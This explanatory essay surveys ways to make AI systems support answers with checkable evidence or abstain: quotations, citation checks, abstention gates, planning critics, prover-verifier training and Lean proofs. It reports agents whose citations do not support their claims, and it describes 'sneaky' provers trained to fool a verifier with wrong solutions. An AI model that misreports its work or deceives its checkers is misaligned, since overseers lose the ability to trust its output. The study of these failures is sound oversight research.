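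When an answer depends on weighing considerations that the model selected, checking that its stated reasons are true isn't enough to show that they led to the answer. Suppose a model advises against hiring someone and gives three true reasons. If the advice depended on the applicant's name, the model might have found three equally true reasons to hire the same person under another name. To detect this, an employer would have to change the name, leave the rest of the application alone and see whether the advice changes.

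Faithfulness also matters when a user wants to predict what the model will do next time, or when the explanation reports an action. If a coding agent writes that it ran the tests and they passed, a good argument that the code is correct doesn't make that report true. To check the report, the user needs the log from the software that runs the tests.

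## Can a system be built that must support its answer or stay silent?

A developer can put a check between the model and the user without changing the model, because a sound argument can justify an answer however the model reached it. The software releases an answer only if its support passes the check. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The support may be a quotation, agreement among repeated answers, a plan that meets written constraints, or a formal proof.

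### Answers with quotations

At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built a system called GopherCite around a language model with 280 billion parameters. It answers a question in four steps:

1. Google Search returns several web pages.
2. The model reads the pages in turn and writes up to 64 candidate answers, each followed by a quotation. Software restricts the tokens it can choose, so that the quotation matches the page word for word.
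3. A smaller model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons, scores each answer with its quotation.
4. The system shows the candidate with the best score, or replies "I don't know" if that score is below a threshold.

Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. The best versions' answers passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Declining about 30% of the questions raised these figures to roughly 90% and 80%. Per 100 factual questions, the system then gave 63 good answers and 7 poor ones, compared with 80 and 20 before, so it lost 17 good answers and removed 13 poor ones. Per 100 questions that asked for an explanation, it lost 11 good answers and removed 19 poor ones. Menick and colleagues trained the answering model to answer every time, so it didn't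 learn to abstain. The system declines only when the second model's score falls below a threshold.

A quotation can support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. Few pages say that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, so there is little text to quote for a true answer. "No US president was ever an AI researcher" is hard to support for the same reason.

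GopherCite also writes its answer before the quotation, so it chooses a quotation to fit the answer it has already given. The scoring model receives the quotation and the page's title but not the rest of the page, where the next sentence might reverse the quotation's meaning.

### Do citations support the sentences they follow?

Current chatbots and research agents usually link to a page and leave the reader to find the relevant passage. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

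Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and agents and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these addresses probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete. When three newer models could call a link checker, their rate of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had flagged. Software that deletes dead links automatically would avoid that problem.

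A bigger weakness is that the cited page may not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents and used language models to compare each cited sentence with the page it linked to.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
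| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column probably understates how well the models cite. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been intended to cover. A claim also failed if the page didn't address it or the judging model's verdict was uncertain, so a failed claim may still be true. But either way, a reader who clicks the link to check a sentence won't find clear support for it.

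Models supported a smaller share of their claims when they were allowed to search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors enter. In Nvidia's AI-Q, several agents pass notes to one another before the last one writes the report. The component that copied excerpts from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of sampled cases, while the agent that turned material into research notes made them in 70.8% of sentences. About 85% of the errors in the finished reports began with the last agent. Roughly a third of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the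 rest were missing or incomplete citations for material it had read. Telling the agent to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

A citation can also be correct without having influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a model that recalls a fact from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. Training a model by rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to prevent this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with their base models on four datasets. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and in the other, the trained agent was slightly worse.

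Onweller and colleagues ran this comparison on finished reports, but a developer could run it before releasing a report and delete every sentence that fails. At the rates in the table, that would remove about 23% of Claude Opus 4.5's cited claims and 61% of GPT-5 Mini's, including some true ones.

### A gate after the model

Many questions arrive with little or no source material. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, proposes a gate that needs only a model's text. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

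- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- P is how similar the answer stays when the software rewords the question.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents supplied, or 0 if there are none.

The gate computes a "support deficit",

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. If all three samples agree, P is 0.8 and C is 0.6, then S is 0.2 and the user sees the answer. If the samples all differ, P is 0.3 and there are no documents, S is 0.79 and the user sees an abstention. The full design also instructs the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient, and stays silent if either the model or the gate calls for it.

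Hintsanen tested the design on 50 hand-written items, ten of which had answers in the documents. For the other 40, the answer was missing or the sources conflicted, so the system was supposed to abstain. The table gives the share of items with a correct answer or abstention.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |
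| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |

A program that never answered would score 80%, about the same as the gate alone. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for the two GPT-4o models and raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score by one item. The instruction itself made both GPT-4o models decline one of the ten answerable questions.

The gate did worst on conflicting evidence. When two documents disagreed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually picked one and stuck to it, and the gate let 7 of 10 such answers through. At the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26), S is 0.54, just under the threshold. All three numbers depend on the model's answer, and none measures whether the documents agree. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions between sources.

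The gate was more useful for a model that followed instructions poorly. On 100 questions with no documents, GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain only 62 times, and the gate raised this to 100. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it also favored abstaining. The full design needs about 22 model calls per question. On this evidence, a developer whose model follows instructions well would gain little from the extra calls.

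### A generator and an outside checker

Agreement among a model's answers is a proxy for correctness, but for some tasks ordinary software can check correctness directly. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans, but are good at guessing candidate plans. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a plan and programs called critics test it. One might check the budget and another the flight times. If any critic finds a problem, the software sends the feedback to the model and prompts it for another plan. The software releases a plan only when every critic that checks correctness accepts it.

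In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds on four kinds of scheduling task. The table gives the share of tasks the model solved alone and in the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans with budgets and preferences | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
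| Meeting as many friends as possible | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Finding a free slot in several calendars | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

These are old models, and their low scores alone are weak evidence about current ones. The division of labour between model and critic matters more, because a weak model makes the system silent more often but can't make a sound critic accept a bad plan. With GPT-4o, the loop ended without an acceptable travel plan on about three-quarters of requests. A user who gets no plan doesn't learn whether the request was impossible or the model failed to find one. For example, when the researchers disguised a simple block-stacking puzzle by renaming its objects and actions, the share solved fell from 82% to about 10%, though a good plan still existed.

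The guarantee covers only what the critics test. In the task about meeting friends, the only critic besides the format check looked for clashes of time and place, so it could accept a workable plan that met three friends when five were possible. People also have to supply the rules. Kambhampati and colleagues want an expert to approve a model of each subject area once, and users to fill in any details missing from each request. Language models can help write the critics, but someone then has to check the critics too.

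A stronger generator can raise coverage, though at a higher cost. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the generator in the loop and reported large gains, but stopped the trip-planning test early because four rounds had already cost $535.

### Training a model to be checkable

For many problems, nobody has written a critic. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained one using school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are without seeing the right answer. The researchers prompt the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewards it for convincing solutions that are right when it is helpful and wrong when it is sneaky. The researchers then retrain the verifier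 on both kinds of solution and repeat the process.

Ideally the result would be both complete and sound. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type can write. Neural networks achieve neither fully, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how close the networks came.

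Training a prover only to get right answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. After training in the game, people could judge the prover's helpful solutions as accurately as those it wrote before training, and more of these solutions were right than before. The prover still got fewer right than one trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

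The game has no option to abstain, but a developer could withhold any solution the verifier scored low. How safe this would be depends on the verifier. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power still gave high scores to some wrong solutions after several rounds. When the verifier was trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks in the study succeeded after the initial round. These attacks came from models trained to deceive, and honest mistakes may be easier to catch. The method also needs known answers for training, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it only on school mathematics.

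### Formal proof

In mathematics, the checker can be almost completely reliable. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the user to write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if a step is invalid or missing. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

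On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. People or other models must read the remaining papers, roughly 400, to check whether their arguments are correct.

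OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel catches this kind of error because a step that needs a plus sign doesn't follow from a line with a minus sign. Three in 722 is a low rate of withdrawal, but it counts only the errors found in the first day.

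The release also shows how much a system may leave unanswered. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. The figures don't separate the failures the model recognised from those that people or software filtered out.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalising it writes "every even *prime* number greater than 2" by mistake, the statement is vacuously true because no such number exists, and the kernel accepts a proof of a few lines. Similarly, a wrong sign in a definition can leave a valid proof about a different object.

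This risk grows if a model writes both the statement and the proof. A faulty statement is often easier to prove than the right one, so a search for any proof that passes will tend to favor faulty statements. It is safer for a mathematician to write or approve the statement and its definitions before the search begins. Proving some familiar facts from the new definitions also helps, because a wrong definition will usually make one of them false. The reader still has far less to check, perhaps a page of statements and definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument.

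### What Marcus and LeCun would build

Marcus wants a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic (rule-based) programs. A network would turn a request for Kalai's birthday into a database query, and a program would look up the date. If the record had no date, the system would abstain without having to judge its confidence. If it had one, the system would cite the record and its source as the reason for its answer. For harder questions, the reason would be the chain of rules that led from the records to the answer.

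The network can still misread the question, for instance by choosing the wrong John Smith, and the program will then return a well-documented answer about the wrong man. Records can be false or out of date. An empty field doesn't show that something is false, so the program must not turn "no record of a conviction" into "never convicted". Much of what people ask, such as why a peace treaty failed, doesn't fit into records.

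Combinations of this kind work well in narrow fields. Kambhampati and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic geometry program, and FunSearch, in which a program evaluates solutions that a language model proposes. The machine-checked papers in OpenAI's release follow the same pattern. The best evidence for Marcus's remedy therefore comes from systems that use the kind of model he criticises, though none of these systems covers general knowledge.

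LeCun's objective-driven design is meant for choosing actions. Its world model predicts the next state from the current state s and action a, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ). The system searches for the actions a₁, a₂, … that give the lowest total cost, Σ C(sₜ). Some parts of the cost measure progress on the task, and others are guardrails that penalise harm.

An agent built this way could predict that deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of a file, and the guardrail cost would rule the action out. The prediction and the cost together would give a reason that a person could inspect. To abstain, the agent would also need a rule, such as to do nothing or ask the owner when even the best plan has a higher predicted cost than waiting. It would also need a measure of how reliable its predictions are. Searching through thousands of plans makes this harder, because the plan with the lowest predicted cost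 is often one whose cost the world model has underestimated.

Demonstrations so far have involved physical tasks. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, used a world model called V-JEPA 2 to plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects. This is some evidence that such planning works, but it doesn't test whether the system stops when it should. The design offers little help with factual questions, because a fact such as someone's birthday isn't the outcome of an action. A world model might still help an agent decide whether a search is worthwhile.

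### Range and trust

| Design | Questions it suits | What passing the check establishes | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Anything a web page states | The words are on the page | The page, and a model's judgement that the words support the answer |
| Abstention gate | Short factual questions | The answer is stable or echoes the documents | That stable answers are right |
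| LLM-Modulo | Plans with written constraints | The plan meets the constraints | The constraints and the critics' code |
| Prover-verifier training | School mathematics so far | A small model gives a high score | The small model |
| Formal proof | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification | The theorem follows from the axioms | The kernel, the statement and the definitions |
| Records and rules (Marcus) | Facts that someone has recorded | The answer follows from the records | The records, the rules and the reading of the question |
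| World model and costs (LeCun) | Choices between actions | The plan has the lowest cost found | The forecast and the costs |

The checks that require the least trust in a model work only when someone can state exactly what a right answer is. Mathematicians and programmers do this routinely, but a person asking about a treaty or a biography can't. For such questions, the system has to rely on web pages and on another model's judgement of what those pages support.

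A single request can contain parts of both kinds, and a developer can check each part differently. In the dog owner's case, the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. A program can refuse to continue until the owner enters the dog's weight, so that the model can't invent one. If the dog weighs 12 kg, the program multiplies and gets 60 mg. The system can quote the prescription line containing the 5 mg figure so that the owner can compare it with the label. The system should defer to the vet on whether 5 mg per kilogram is a sensible dose for this dog.
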